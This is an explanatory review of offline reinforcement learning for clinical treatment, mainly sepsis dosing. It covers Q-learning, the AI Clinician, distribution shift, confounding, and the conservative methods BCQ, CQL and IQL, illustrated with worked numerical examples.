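# Safe and reliable offline reinforcement learning in healthcare: distribution shift and clinical validation

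## What is offline reinforcement learning in medicine?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed collection of past records. In medicine, the records describe previously treated patients, and the rule, called a policy, maps a patient's current condition to a treatment. The computer does not test treatments on new patients while it learns. Most of the work concerns intensive care, where hospitals store detailed measurements and clinicians adjust treatment many times a day. Zhao (2026) observes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that reinforcement learning in healthcare is usually offline, and that most of what it has produced remains far from routine use.

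### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a faulty response of the body to an infection. It is the field's standard test problem and the running example here. The example involves two treatments, intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. When fluids alone no longer keep the pressure up, the patient is in septic shock. Over 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an analysis of who is accountable for the safety of clinical AI. Clinicians traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it brought no further improvement and only then starting a vasopressor. They still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, and about whether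 one pressure target suits everyone.

Dosing is a sequential problem because each dose changes the patient's condition before the next one. Extra fluid may raise blood pressure now but cause fluid to build up in the lungs later, and the patient may then need a ventilator. A clinician who judged each dose only by the next blood pressure reading would miss this delayed harm.

Offline reinforcement learning usually models treatment as a Markov decision process, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines in general terms. At each time step, the patient is in a *state* s, a summary of information such as vital signs, laboratory results and history. The clinician gives a *treatment* a (called an "action" in the general literature), and the patient moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). Each step receives a numerical *reward* r, for example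 a positive number for survival. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and treatment, not on anything earlier. For patients this holds at best approximately, because a chart shows only part of the physiology, though researchers can include some of the history in the state.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the patient's course:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

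Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each treatment in each state, and the aim is to find the one with the highest expected return. The *behaviour policy* is the pattern of treatment that the clinicians in the records followed. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers who need it have to estimate it from the same records.

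### Q-values and the Bellman update

Most methods in this field estimate the *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the expected return if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the policy chooses all later treatments. If the Q-values are accurate, the best treatment in any state is the one with the highest value, but estimating them accurately is difficult.

The standard way to compute them rests on a relation between one step and the next, the Bellman equation:

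Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

E stands for the average over the possible next states s′ and the treatments a′ that the policy would then choose. The value of a treatment is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. An algorithm can therefore learn from a single step without following the patient to the end, because it can use its own estimate of the next state's value.

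Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this type, looks for the best policy directly by assuming the best treatment at the next step. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give its update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all treatments a′ available in the next state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose the current estimate for a moderate fluid dose is 40. A record shows a patient who received that dose, earned no reward at that step, and moved to a state where the best treatment has an estimated value of 60. With γ = 0.99 the new evidence points to 59.4, which is 19.4 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 41.94. After many passes through the records, the reward for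 survival or death at the end of each stay has spread back to the decisions that came before it.

If there are only a few hundred states, the algorithm can store its Q-values in a table. Continuous measurements require a function that generalises between similar patients, now often a neural network. Riachi and colleagues state that the tabular version must visit every combination of state and treatment infinitely often to reach the correct values. No hospital archive comes close to meeting this condition, yet the maximum in the update ranges over every treatment on the list, including those that clinicians rarely gave in that state.

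### Why the learning happens offline

Outside medicine, reinforcement learning roughly meets the condition by exploring. A program that learns a game plays it millions of times and sometimes makes a random move, in case it turns out better than expected. In a hospital, this would mean giving a random vasopressor dose to someone in septic shock. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja, in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, treat such experiments on critically ill patients as impossible, and give this as the reason almost all applications in critical care learn offline.

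Some experiments with patients are still acceptable. Randomised trials compare a small number of treatments that clinicians already consider defensible, and Zhao notes that programmes can randomise quickly and often where the stakes are low, as with phone reminders. In intensive care, the stakes are high and there are few conclusive trials. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure of 9% for the share of intensive-care treatment recommendations that rest on randomised trials. Clinicians still make decisions every day without such evidence, and offline reinforcement learning is attractive because it can learn from the records of those decisions.

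Q-learning and other "off-policy" methods can learn about one policy from data that another policy generated, but they ordinarily still gather new data during training. In the usual arrangement, which Levine and colleagues describe, the algorithm stores its experience in a buffer, trains on the whole buffer, and uses the updated policy to collect more. If it overestimates a treatment's value, it will soon try that treatment and can correct the estimate from the result. In offline learning, the behaviour policy generates the data once, and the dataset stays fixed during training. An overestimate then persists because the algorithm cannot try the treatment.

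Simulated patients partly solve the problem of testing a policy without treating real ones. In MedGym, the simulator from *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learns from a fixed dataset and then treats simulated patients while researchers observe what it does. Testing a policy learned from hospital records in the same way involves real patients.

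Offline reinforcement learning also differs from the risk scores that many hospitals already use. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, describe the contrast as "what will happen" against "what should be done". A risk model may correctly forecast that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, but the forecast does not show whether fluid, a vasopressor or both would prevent it. The training data also differ. A risk model trains on past patients who are known to have deteriorated or not. Treatment records show what the clinician did and how the patient fared, but not how the same patient would have fared on a different dose. Offline reinforcement learning has to estimate that outcome from similar patients who received the other dose, and if the records contain none, the estimate is a guess.

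### The databases

Most of the data come from a few American databases. The most widely used is MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an anonymised and openly accessible database of over 60,000 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. It holds vital signs, laboratory tests, drugs, procedures and clinical notes. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers more recent admissions to the same hospital.

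The eICU data come instead from a Philips remote monitoring service that supports intensive-care units across the United States. The full archive, held by the eICU Research Institute (eRI), contains more than 3.3 million admissions and has restricted access. The eICU Collaborative Research Database is a free sample of over 200,000 stays. Data this broad are also messy. One team that worked with the full archive found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine alone.

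### The AI Clinician

That team had built the AI Clinician, the system whose design much of the later sepsis work copied. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported it in *Nature Medicine*. Its main settings were these:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Development data | 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III |
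| Test data | 79,073 admissions from 128 units in the eRI archive |
| Period covered | In MIMIC-III, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it |
| Time step | 4 hours, so at most 18 steps per patient |
| State | One of 750 clusters, formed from 48 variables, plus two end states for death and discharge |
| Treatment | 5 levels of fluid × 5 levels of vasopressor = 25 combinations |
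| Reward | +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, nothing in between |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per step |

The clusters came from k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts similar data points into a chosen number of groups. Each patient's chart became a sequence of clusters, one for every four hours. For each drug, the lowest level meant no dose, and the other four divided the doses clinicians had given into quarters. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 18 steps away keeps about 83% of its weight, so late deaths counted nearly as much as early ones.

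The learning method was simple by current standards. The team counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each dose combination and turned the counts into transition probabilities. It then applied policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of a policy with the Bellman equation and switching each state to its highest-valued treatment, until the policy stops changing. The team did this for 500 different clusterings and kept the model with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. It trained each model on a random 80% of the Boston admissions (13,666) and compared the models on the other 3,417. Later accounts, such as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, say that the system trained on 17,083 patients, but that is the size of the whole cohort.

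On the eRI data, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' policy, on a scale from −100 to +100. The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. It would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the records. These values are estimates from past records, and other researchers disputed them within months.

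Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), calling their system a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They had chosen 90-day survival as the reward because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes worsened survival. They conceded that the four-hour time step was coarse, a first compromise between the data available and the speed at which patients change. Other groups have since examined the harm it can do.

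The reply also describes an early safeguard. The team had removed transitions seen fewer than five times from the model, so that the policy could choose only treatments that clinicians had given reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the policy's recommendation. That is a modest standard, and the policy did not meet it in the other 237 states, almost a third of the total.

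The design spread quickly, helped by public code and an accessible database. By March 2019 the team counted well over a dozen preprints that used its sepsis dataset. In *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) used 38 variables and patients from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. They switched to Q-learning but kept the four-hour steps, the k-means states, the five-by-five grid of doses and the reward for 90-day survival. Shared settings make studies easier to compare, but a weakness in the original choices may recur in many papers that look independent.

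### Other uses

Sepsis is one of many applications. Liu and colleagues found 21 studies in critical care from 2010 to 2019, of which 16 concerned the dose of a drug and three the timing of an intervention. One of the timing studies assessed every ten minutes whether a patient was ready to come off a mechanical ventilator, and other groups have worked on the ventilator's settings. Blood sugar control is another common application. *Representation and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Glycemic Control in Septic Patients* (2017) sought the best hourly glucose target, later work addressed insulin after heart surgery, and *Insulin4RL* (2026) covers real-time insulin management in intensive care. Diuretics, which make the kidneys shed fluid, and corticosteroids, which dampen inflammation, involve similar decisions about when to start, how much to give and when to stop.

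### Three separate problems

In all these uses, a safe policy needs sound data, sound learning and sound testing, and success at one does not make up for failure at another. Suppose clinicians gave the most vasopressor to the patients who looked worst to them, but the chart does not record what they saw. The drug will then appear more dangerous than it is. Statisticians call this confounding, and an algorithm that stays within the recorded treatments will still reproduce the error. Zhao makes the same point about conservative methods, which penalize treatments that have little support in the data. These methods limit guesswork beyond the records, but they cannot recover a treatment effect that cannot be learned from the records. Even a flawless method applied to flawless data would still need testing, because the policy has to work on a ward where clinicians may change its advice, delay it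 or ignore it.

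## How does distribution shift make a treatment policy unsafe?

A policy learned from past records can improve on clinicians only by departing from what they usually did. Those departures create cases that differ from the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. Levine and colleagues point out that most machine-learning tools work well only when new cases resemble the training data.

Distribution shift can arise in three ways. A policy may choose treatments that clinicians rarely or never chose for patients in the same state. Its earlier treatments may bring patients into states that the records hardly cover. Or a hospital may use the policy on patients unlike those in the records, because it serves a different population or because practice has changed since the records were made. A change of hospital or year can make any clinical prediction model less reliable. Unfamiliar treatments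 and states can cause harm even at the hospital that supplied the records.

### Five survivors

Suppose the records hold 1,000 decisions about vasopressor dose for patients in one state, each the last decision of the patient's stay. Survival earns +100 and death −100, as in the AI Clinician. The other numbers are invented.

| Dose | Decisions | Survivors | Survival rate | Plausible range (95% interval) | Estimated value |
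|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 720 | 80% | 77–83% | 60 |
| Medium | 95 | 70 | 74% | 64–82% | 47 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 100% | 48–100% | 100 |

An algorithm that chooses the dose with the best average survival would choose the high dose, based on five patients. If the true survival rate on that dose were 60%, much worse than on the low dose, all five would still survive about 8% of the time. Such a misleading result is more likely to appear somewhere in a large table of doses and states. If a state had ten rarely used doses, each given to five patients and each with a true survival rate of 60%, at least one would show a perfect record about 55% of the time.

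The AI Clinician had to estimate a value for each of 18,750 pairs of patient state and dose combination, and its training admissions contained at most about 13 decisions per pair on average. The team's minimum of five recorded transitions per pair would not have excluded the high dose in this example.

Bad luck in the sample does much less damage. If all five patients had died, the algorithm would have rejected the high dose and used the low one, which may well have been the better choice anyway. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) makes the general point that even when value estimates are not too high on average, an algorithm that always takes the highest estimate selects the ones that are too high.

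Something similar may have happened with real data. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined a sepsis policy with clinicians and found that it tended to recommend high vasopressor doses. They thought small samples might be the cause.

Measures of uncertainty help only partly. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) used the bootstrap, drawing 100 random samples of patients from their data, with replacement, and relearning the values each time. A value that changes a lot between samples is uncertain. But the five high-dose patients all survived, so the dose has 100% survival in every sample that includes any of them, and the bootstrap would show no uncertainty about it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the method cannot detect a coincidence already present in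 the training data.

### How the maximum passes the error back

The damage spreads to earlier decisions through the maximum in the Bellman update. Call the state in the table X, and consider patients one step earlier, who can receive treatment A or treatment B. Treatment A always leads to X. Treatment B leads to a state with a well-established value of 70, which corresponds to 85% survival. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the update gives

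Q(A) = 0.99 × max(60, 47, 100) = 99

Q(B) = 0.99 × 70 = 69.3

The algorithm chooses A. If true survival on the high dose is 60%, the high dose has a true value of 20, and A followed by the high dose is worth 19.8. The policy would then move patients from an 85% chance of survival to a 60% chance. Even if thousands of patients received treatment A and the records correctly show their condition afterwards, A's estimated value is still wrong because it depends on the outcomes of five patients one step later.

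Fujimoto and colleagues derive an exact formula for this error when the values are in a table. With ε for the true value minus the estimated value under a given policy, it reads

ε(s, a) = Σ [ (T − T̂) · (r + γ V̂(s′)) + T · γ · ε(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the true probability of reaching s′, T̂ is its frequency in the records, V̂(s′) is the estimated value of s′ under the policy, and ε(s′) is the error at s′, averaged over the treatments the policy would choose. The first product is new error, which arises because the frequencies in the records differ from the treatment's true probabilities. The second product is error carried back from later states.

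For the high dose, the probability of survival estimated from the records is 1, but the true probability is 0.6. The estimated probability of death is 0, but the true probability is 0.4. The new error is therefore (0.6 − 1) × 100 + (0.4 − 0) × (−100) = −80, the difference between the true value of 20 and the estimated value of 100. Treatment A has no new error, but it inherits an error of 0.99 × (−80) = −79.2. If A led to X only half the time, it would inherit half as much. Discounting reduces the error only slightly, and about 90% of it remains ten steps back.

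### Treatments that no record contains

Small-sample error shrinks as more patients receive a treatment. With 500 high-dose patients instead of five, the estimate would be close to the true 60% and the algorithm would stop recommending the high dose. More records of the same practice can't correct the estimate for a treatment that nobody received, because they would still contain no cases of it.

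A theorem of Fujimoto and colleagues implies that when an algorithm stores its value estimates in a table, an untried treatment keeps its starting value. This alone can cause harm. Suppose 60% of patients in a very severe state die whatever clinicians give them, so every recorded treatment is worth −20. An untried treatment with a starting value of 0 then looks better than all of them.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that policies learned from the records of 19,275 sepsis patients tended to recommend minimal treatment for those with the worst organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With no data on similar patients left untreated, the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which was rare, above treatments with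 known poor results.

A neural network returns a value for any dose, even one absent from the records, by extending the pattern it learned from other doses. Suppose the records include fluid doses of up to one litre per step, and survival improves with dose over that range. A network fitted to them may predict even better survival at three litres, a volume that could fill the patient's lungs with fluid. This is a simple case of *extrapolation error*. Fujimoto and colleagues, who introduced the term, define it more broadly as error caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the states and treatments the policy would produce.

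They list three causes: absent data, as with the three litres; a finite sample, as with the five survivors; and a mismatch in training. Training reduces the network's average error over the records, so the 900 low-dose decisions together carry 180 times the weight of the five high-dose ones, and the fit may be poor at the high doses the policy would choose.

The experiments used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on a fixed set of data that another DDPG agent collected. In one setting, the two agents learned at the same time from identical data, and the only difference was that one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did worse in every trial. In another setting, the data came from an expert. The learner soon chose actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and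 it failed to learn the task.

The expert setting is perhaps the closest to a hospital. Clinicians almost never give doses they consider dangerous, so the records contain almost no evidence that those doses are dangerous. Levine and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which the data come from random actions and standard algorithms can do very well because no action is unfamiliar. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh et al., 2023) describes medical records, by contrast, as heavily imbalanced between treatments, sometimes with the inferior treatment the more common one.

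Results from a hopping robot may not apply directly to drug doses, because most medical studies have the policy choose from a short list of doses rather than a continuous range, which leaves fewer doses to extrapolate to. But a short list is not enough to make a policy safe. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had generated their data, even though they were tested on Atari video games with a fixed set of moves.

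A larger dataset does not necessarily help either. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a simulated runner's performance first improves during offline training and then falls sharply. The fall persisted when the researchers enlarged the dataset, which suggests that the cause was not overfitting, where a model memorises the quirks of a small dataset. Longer training worsened the problem because each round of updates built on the inflated value estimates from the previous round.

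Nambiar and colleagues report that studies of treatment have mostly used double deep Q-networks. This method was designed for learning with fresh data and is only a partial remedy here. One network picks the next treatment and another estimates its value, which reduces the overestimation caused by random noise in a single network. But both networks train on the same records, so if no patient in those records received three litres, neither network has a sound basis for valuing that dose. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), a paper from outside medicine, dates the methods built specifically for offline data to the years after 2019, when the problem had become clear.

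### Familiar treatments, unfamiliar patients

A policy can recommend a sequence of treatments that is rare or missing in the records even if none of the individual treatments is rare. Suppose that clinicians gave a litre of fluid in 10% of their decisions in every state along some course of illness, so each decision has good support in the data. Now suppose the policy recommends a litre at each of six four-hour steps. If clinicians decided independently at each step, one patient in a million would have received that sequence, and the 17,083 sepsis admissions used to develop the AI Clinician would probably include none. The true figure would be higher because real decisions are not independent, as some clinicians favour fluid throughout. Even so, a patient who has received six litres in a day may be in a condition for which the records contain few similar cases.

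Levine and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar states from rare treatments by when they cause harm. Rare treatments corrupt training because the Q-learning update takes a maximum over all treatments, including rare ones. Unfamiliar states do not affect training in ordinary Q-learning, which evaluates only states in the records, but they appear once the policy is in use. A developer may therefore see stable training and sensible values without any sign of the problem.

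The software may also give clinicians no warning at the bedside that a patient is unusual, because clustering assigns every patient to the nearest state. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, since an outlier can be grouped with patients who are mostly very different. The policy would then treat the patient who has already received six litres of fluid as an ordinary member of that group.

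Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, raise the same concern about conservative methods that penalise unfamiliar treatments but not unfamiliar states. They warn that these states may be unsafe or may not correspond to any clinically valid condition.

Errors compound once a patient reaches a state unlike those in the records. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about imitation, which should be easier than improving on clinicians. Suppose someone labels every recorded state with the correct treatment, and the policy learns to copy the labels with an error rate of ε per step on similar states. If that rate always held, the policy would make about Hε mistakes over H steps. But any mistake may take the patient to an unfamiliar state, where the rate no longer holds and the policy may choose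 wrongly at every remaining step. There are H chances to make a first mistake and up to H steps of error after it, so the best general bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε. Letting the policy act and then labelling the new states it reaches brings the bound back to Hε.

For the AI Clinician's 18 steps (H) and an error rate of 1% (ε), Hε is 0.18 mistakes per patient and H²ε is 3.24. These are worst-case bounds, which allow for a policy that never recovers from a mistake. In practice, the patient's own physiology or a clinician who rejects the policy's recommendation may return the patient to a state that the training data covers.

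### Why confounding is a different fault

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 patients are sturdy, with a 95% chance of survival, and half are frail, with a 65% chance, so that survival is 80% overall. The dose makes no difference to anyone, and the chart does not record who is sturdy. If clinicians could see who was sturdy and gave the high dose only to those patients, there would be a 77% chance that all five who received it survived, so the perfect record would be the expected result even though the dose did not cause it.

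More data of the same kind would not correct this. Two hundred thousand decisions made in the same way would include 1,000 high doses, with about 950 survivors. The estimate would be precise to within 1.4 percentage points but would still overstate an average patient's survival on the high dose by 15 points. This is confounding, in which the patients who received a treatment differ from those who did not, whereas poor support means that too few comparable patients received it. Randomly assigning doses would remove the confounding, because sturdy and frail patients would then be equally likely to receive each dose.

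In sepsis, the bias more often runs in the opposite direction, making treatment look harmful because the sickest patients receive the most. Zhao calls the unrecorded reasons for treating these patients differently the core identification problem of the acute-care studies. Liu and colleagues show how it affects a learned policy. When their method grouped patients with and without septic shock into the same state, those in shock typically received much more vasopressor, so clinicians were evidently using information that the state left out. An algorithm that treats the two groups as one associates less treatment with better survival and recommends less for everyone.

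Some of that information was in the chart but was lost in the clustering. When the team rebuilt the states around the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, the gap in doses narrowed, though some mixing remained. This method cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

The distinction matters in practice because the two faults can produce the same bad advice. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues examined undertreated the sickest patients, mainly because the records contained so few such patients who had gone untreated. Conservative methods, whose basic idea is to avoid treatment choices that are rare in the records, could prevent that. They would not prevent the undertreatment that Liu and colleagues describe, because the records contain many patients in the same state who received little treatment and did well.

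High statistical confidence does not rule out errors caused by confounders missing from the records. The system built by Liu and colleagues rated 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded decisions as worse than its own recommendation, with 99% confidence, but that confidence level accounts only for sampling error. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no calculation on the data can prove that the records include every confounder, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of the disease. Liu and colleagues concede that clinicians who have more information about the patient than the system does would probably achieve better outcomes, even where the system's estimates rank the clinicians' policy lower.

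## How well do conservative methods work?

Three conservative methods recur in medical studies. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes rare treatments, conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers their estimated values, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns without estimating the value of treatments absent from the records.

The 1,000 vasopressor decisions from the previous section show how the methods differ. Of the 1,000 patients in state X, clinicians gave 900 the low dose, 95 the medium dose and five the high dose. All five patients on the high dose survived by luck, so ordinary Q-learning ranks the high dose highest. From here on, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a value is a survival rate.

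### BCQ: a shorter list of treatments

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ in 2018. When there is a fixed list of treatments, the algorithm first estimates the behaviour policy, then removes every treatment whose probability under that policy falls below a cutoff, usually a fraction of the probability of the most common treatment in that state. The Bellman update takes its maximum over only the remaining treatments, and the final policy also chooses only from these.

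Suppose the cutoff is 10%. The method keeps the medium dose, which clinicians gave 10.6% as often as the low dose, and excludes the high dose, which they gave 0.6% as often. State X is now worth 0.80, so treatment A, which leads there, is worth 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79. Treatment B, which leads to a state with 85% survival, is worth 0.84. The policy therefore correctly chooses B.

The result depends on the cutoff. At 0.5%, the high dose is allowed again, with its value of 1.00, and at 30%, the medium dose is excluded too. The cutoff is also based on a treatment's share of recorded decisions, not on how many patients received it. In a state with ten recorded decisions, a treatment given three times would pass a 30% cutoff, although three patients are even weaker evidence than five.

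### CQL: lower values for rare treatments

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave every treatment on the list and change the quantity that training minimises:

L(Q) = α · ( E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

The last term is the ordinary error, the squared distance between the estimate and its Bellman target y. In the new bracketed term, E_μ averages the Q-values over a distribution μ of treatments that the developer specifies, and E_β averages them over the treatments in the records. Minimising this term lowers the values of treatments that are more common under μ than in the records, and raises the rest. α sets the strength of this effect and is unrelated to the learning rate α in section one.

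When the values are in a table, the effect of one update has an exact form. For a single treatment with recorded frequency β, the loss is α(μ − β)Q + ½β(Q − y)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

Q = y − α(μ/β − 1)

If μ is uniform, each of the three doses has μ = 1/3. The recorded frequencies β are 0.9 for the low dose, 0.095 for the medium dose and 0.005 for the high dose, so μ/β − 1 is −0.63, 2.51 and 65.67, respectively.

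| α | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | Dose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.737 | 1.000 | High |
| 0.003 | 0.802 | 0.729 | 0.803 | High |
| 0.01 | 0.806 | 0.712 | 0.343 | Low |
| 0.5 | 1.115 | −0.518 | −31.8 | Low |

CQL stops choosing the dangerous dose in state X when α rises above about 0.00302. Just below that point, it still gives the dangerous dose to patients in X, but its earlier choice of treatment no longer steers patients towards X, because treatment A is now worth 0.99 × 0.803 = 0.795, less than B's 0.84.

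The values in the last row are no longer valid survival rates, which cannot be 111% or negative. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that CQL may overestimate the value of common treatments. Their guarantee covers the policy as a whole. If α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates the underestimate to the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy departs from recorded practice. In the example, the divergence is 0.11 for a policy that always gives the low dose and 199 for one that always gives the high dose.

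A suitable α depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reward were +100 for survival and −100 for death, as in the AI Clinician, the switch would come at an α of about 0.6 instead of 0.003. An α from one study is therefore a poor guide to how cautious another study's policy is.

The amount of data also matters. CQL's correction depends on how frequently a treatment was chosen, but not on how many patients received it. Suppose 200,000 decisions included 1,000 high doses, and those patients showed, without any confounding, that the high dose gives 95% survival. At α = 0.01, CQL would still value the high dose at 0.29 and reject it, even though it is the best treatment available. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as the dataset grows. A developer who reuses an α from a small dataset on a larger one may therefore get a policy that rejects treatments with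 good evidence behind them.

The uniform μ is a simplification. A common version of CQL weights each treatment by the exponential of its current Q-value, so it pushes down hardest on the treatments with the highest Q-values. The Q-values here are similar, so the weights would start close to uniform, at 0.32, 0.30 and 0.39.

### IQL: learning only from recorded treatments

CQL computes values for unrecorded treatments and then pushes them down. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid computing them during training. Their method learns a second function, V(s), the value of a state, by minimising an *expectile loss* over the recorded treatments:

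L_V = E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u² ], where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, and V settles at the average value of the treatments clinicians gave. With τ = 0.9, a treatment better than V counts nine times as much as one that is worse by the same amount, so V moves up towards the best recorded treatment. The Q-values then come from

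L_Q = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ]

This loss has no maximum over treatments, so a three-litre fluid dose that no patient received cannot enter the calculation. L_Q averages over what happened to patients after the same treatment, so one lucky recovery does not make a treatment look good, while L_V gives more weight to the better treatments.

For state X, V would be 0.795 at τ = 0.5, 0.799 at 0.8, 0.803 at 0.9, 0.862 at 0.99 and 0.966 at 0.999. At moderate values of τ, the five survivors barely affect earlier decisions, but the misleadingly high estimate returns as τ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data, and 0.7 as a compromise between using the best recorded choices and trusting noise.

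IQL learns its policy in a separate step, by imitating clinicians with more weight on their better decisions. Each recorded decision is weighted by exp(k(Q − V)), where k is another setting, the inverse temperature. Clinicians gave the high dose to 0.5% of patients in state X. With τ = 0.8, the policy would give it to about 4% at k = 10 and 69% at k = 30. IQL protects against choosing treatments missing from the records, but it can still favor a recorded treatment that did well by chance.

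Technical choices with no obvious clinical meaning also affect performance. In tests outside medicine, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) improved CQL substantially by changing the learning rate, the type of network unit and the number of actions sampled for the penalty. Removing one component of the policy network reduced performance by 17%.

### Early results: ventilation, diabetes and sepsis

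The first medical studies of CQL mainly compared it with double deep Q-networks. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) built DeepVent, which recommends three ventilator settings every four hours during the first 72 hours of ventilation: the volume of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out (PEEP) and the share of oxygen in the air. Each setting has seven levels, giving 343 combinations. The team trained DeepVent on MIMIC-III with a reward of +1 for 90-day survival and −1 for death, and chose α = 0.1 from five candidates.

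The clearest finding was that the double deep Q-network often recommended unsafe breaths, above 15 ml per kilogram of ideal body weight. Clinicians rarely use this range, and earlier research links it to lung injury. DeepVent mostly stayed between 5 and 7.5 ml per kilogram. The average estimated value of the double network's policy also exceeded 1, the highest possible return, while DeepVent's stayed below 1.

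DeepVent's claimed advantage over physicians is less clear. Its estimated value was 0.743, compared with 0.502 for physicians and 0.572 for a network trained only to copy them. Kondrup and colleagues calculated the physicians' value from recorded returns but estimated the other two with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second Q-function to predict a policy's return. This difference in method may account for some of DeepVent's 0.24 lead, because the copying network also scored 0.07 higher than the physicians and had no obvious reason to do better than them.

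DeepVent also used a discount factor of 0.75. With that discount factor, about 6% of an error in a value estimate remains ten steps back, compared with 90% at 0.99, so a low discount factor is also a form of caution. But it also means that a survival reward 17 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight in the first decision.

In 2023, Nambiar and colleagues tested CQL on two problems, one of which was diabetes treatment. For diabetes, they used 1.3 million outpatient visits by 71,863 patients in Singapore, with 13 options at each visit, such as raising a dose or starting a new drug. The reward favoured blood sugar within target and penalised dangerously low blood sugar, complications and death. CQL with α = 1 matched the clinician's decision at 62.5% of visits, compared with 1.5% for the double deep Q-network. CQL's recommendations stayed within each of four prescribing limits, such as avoiding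 metformin in severe kidney disease, at least 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% to 94.3% for the double deep Q-network.

CQL also reproduced a known weakness of standard care, which is that treatment often isn't intensified when blood sugar is above target. Clinicians intensified it at 40.3% of these visits, and Nambiar and colleagues suggest that they may lack time or expertise. CQL with α = 1 intensified treatment at only 37.8%, but lowering α to 0.1 raised this to 57.5%.

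To address this, the team used transition sampling, which changes how often each treatment appears in the training data. The strongest version draws the same number of records for every treatment, discarding some records of common treatments and repeating records of rare ones. It raised the intensification rate to 76.1% and gave the highest estimated return, 5.7 compared with 3.7 for CQL with α = 1. But compliance with the limit on sulphonylureas (a class of diabetes drugs) in patients over 70 fell from 98.7% to 93.1%, the same as for the double network.

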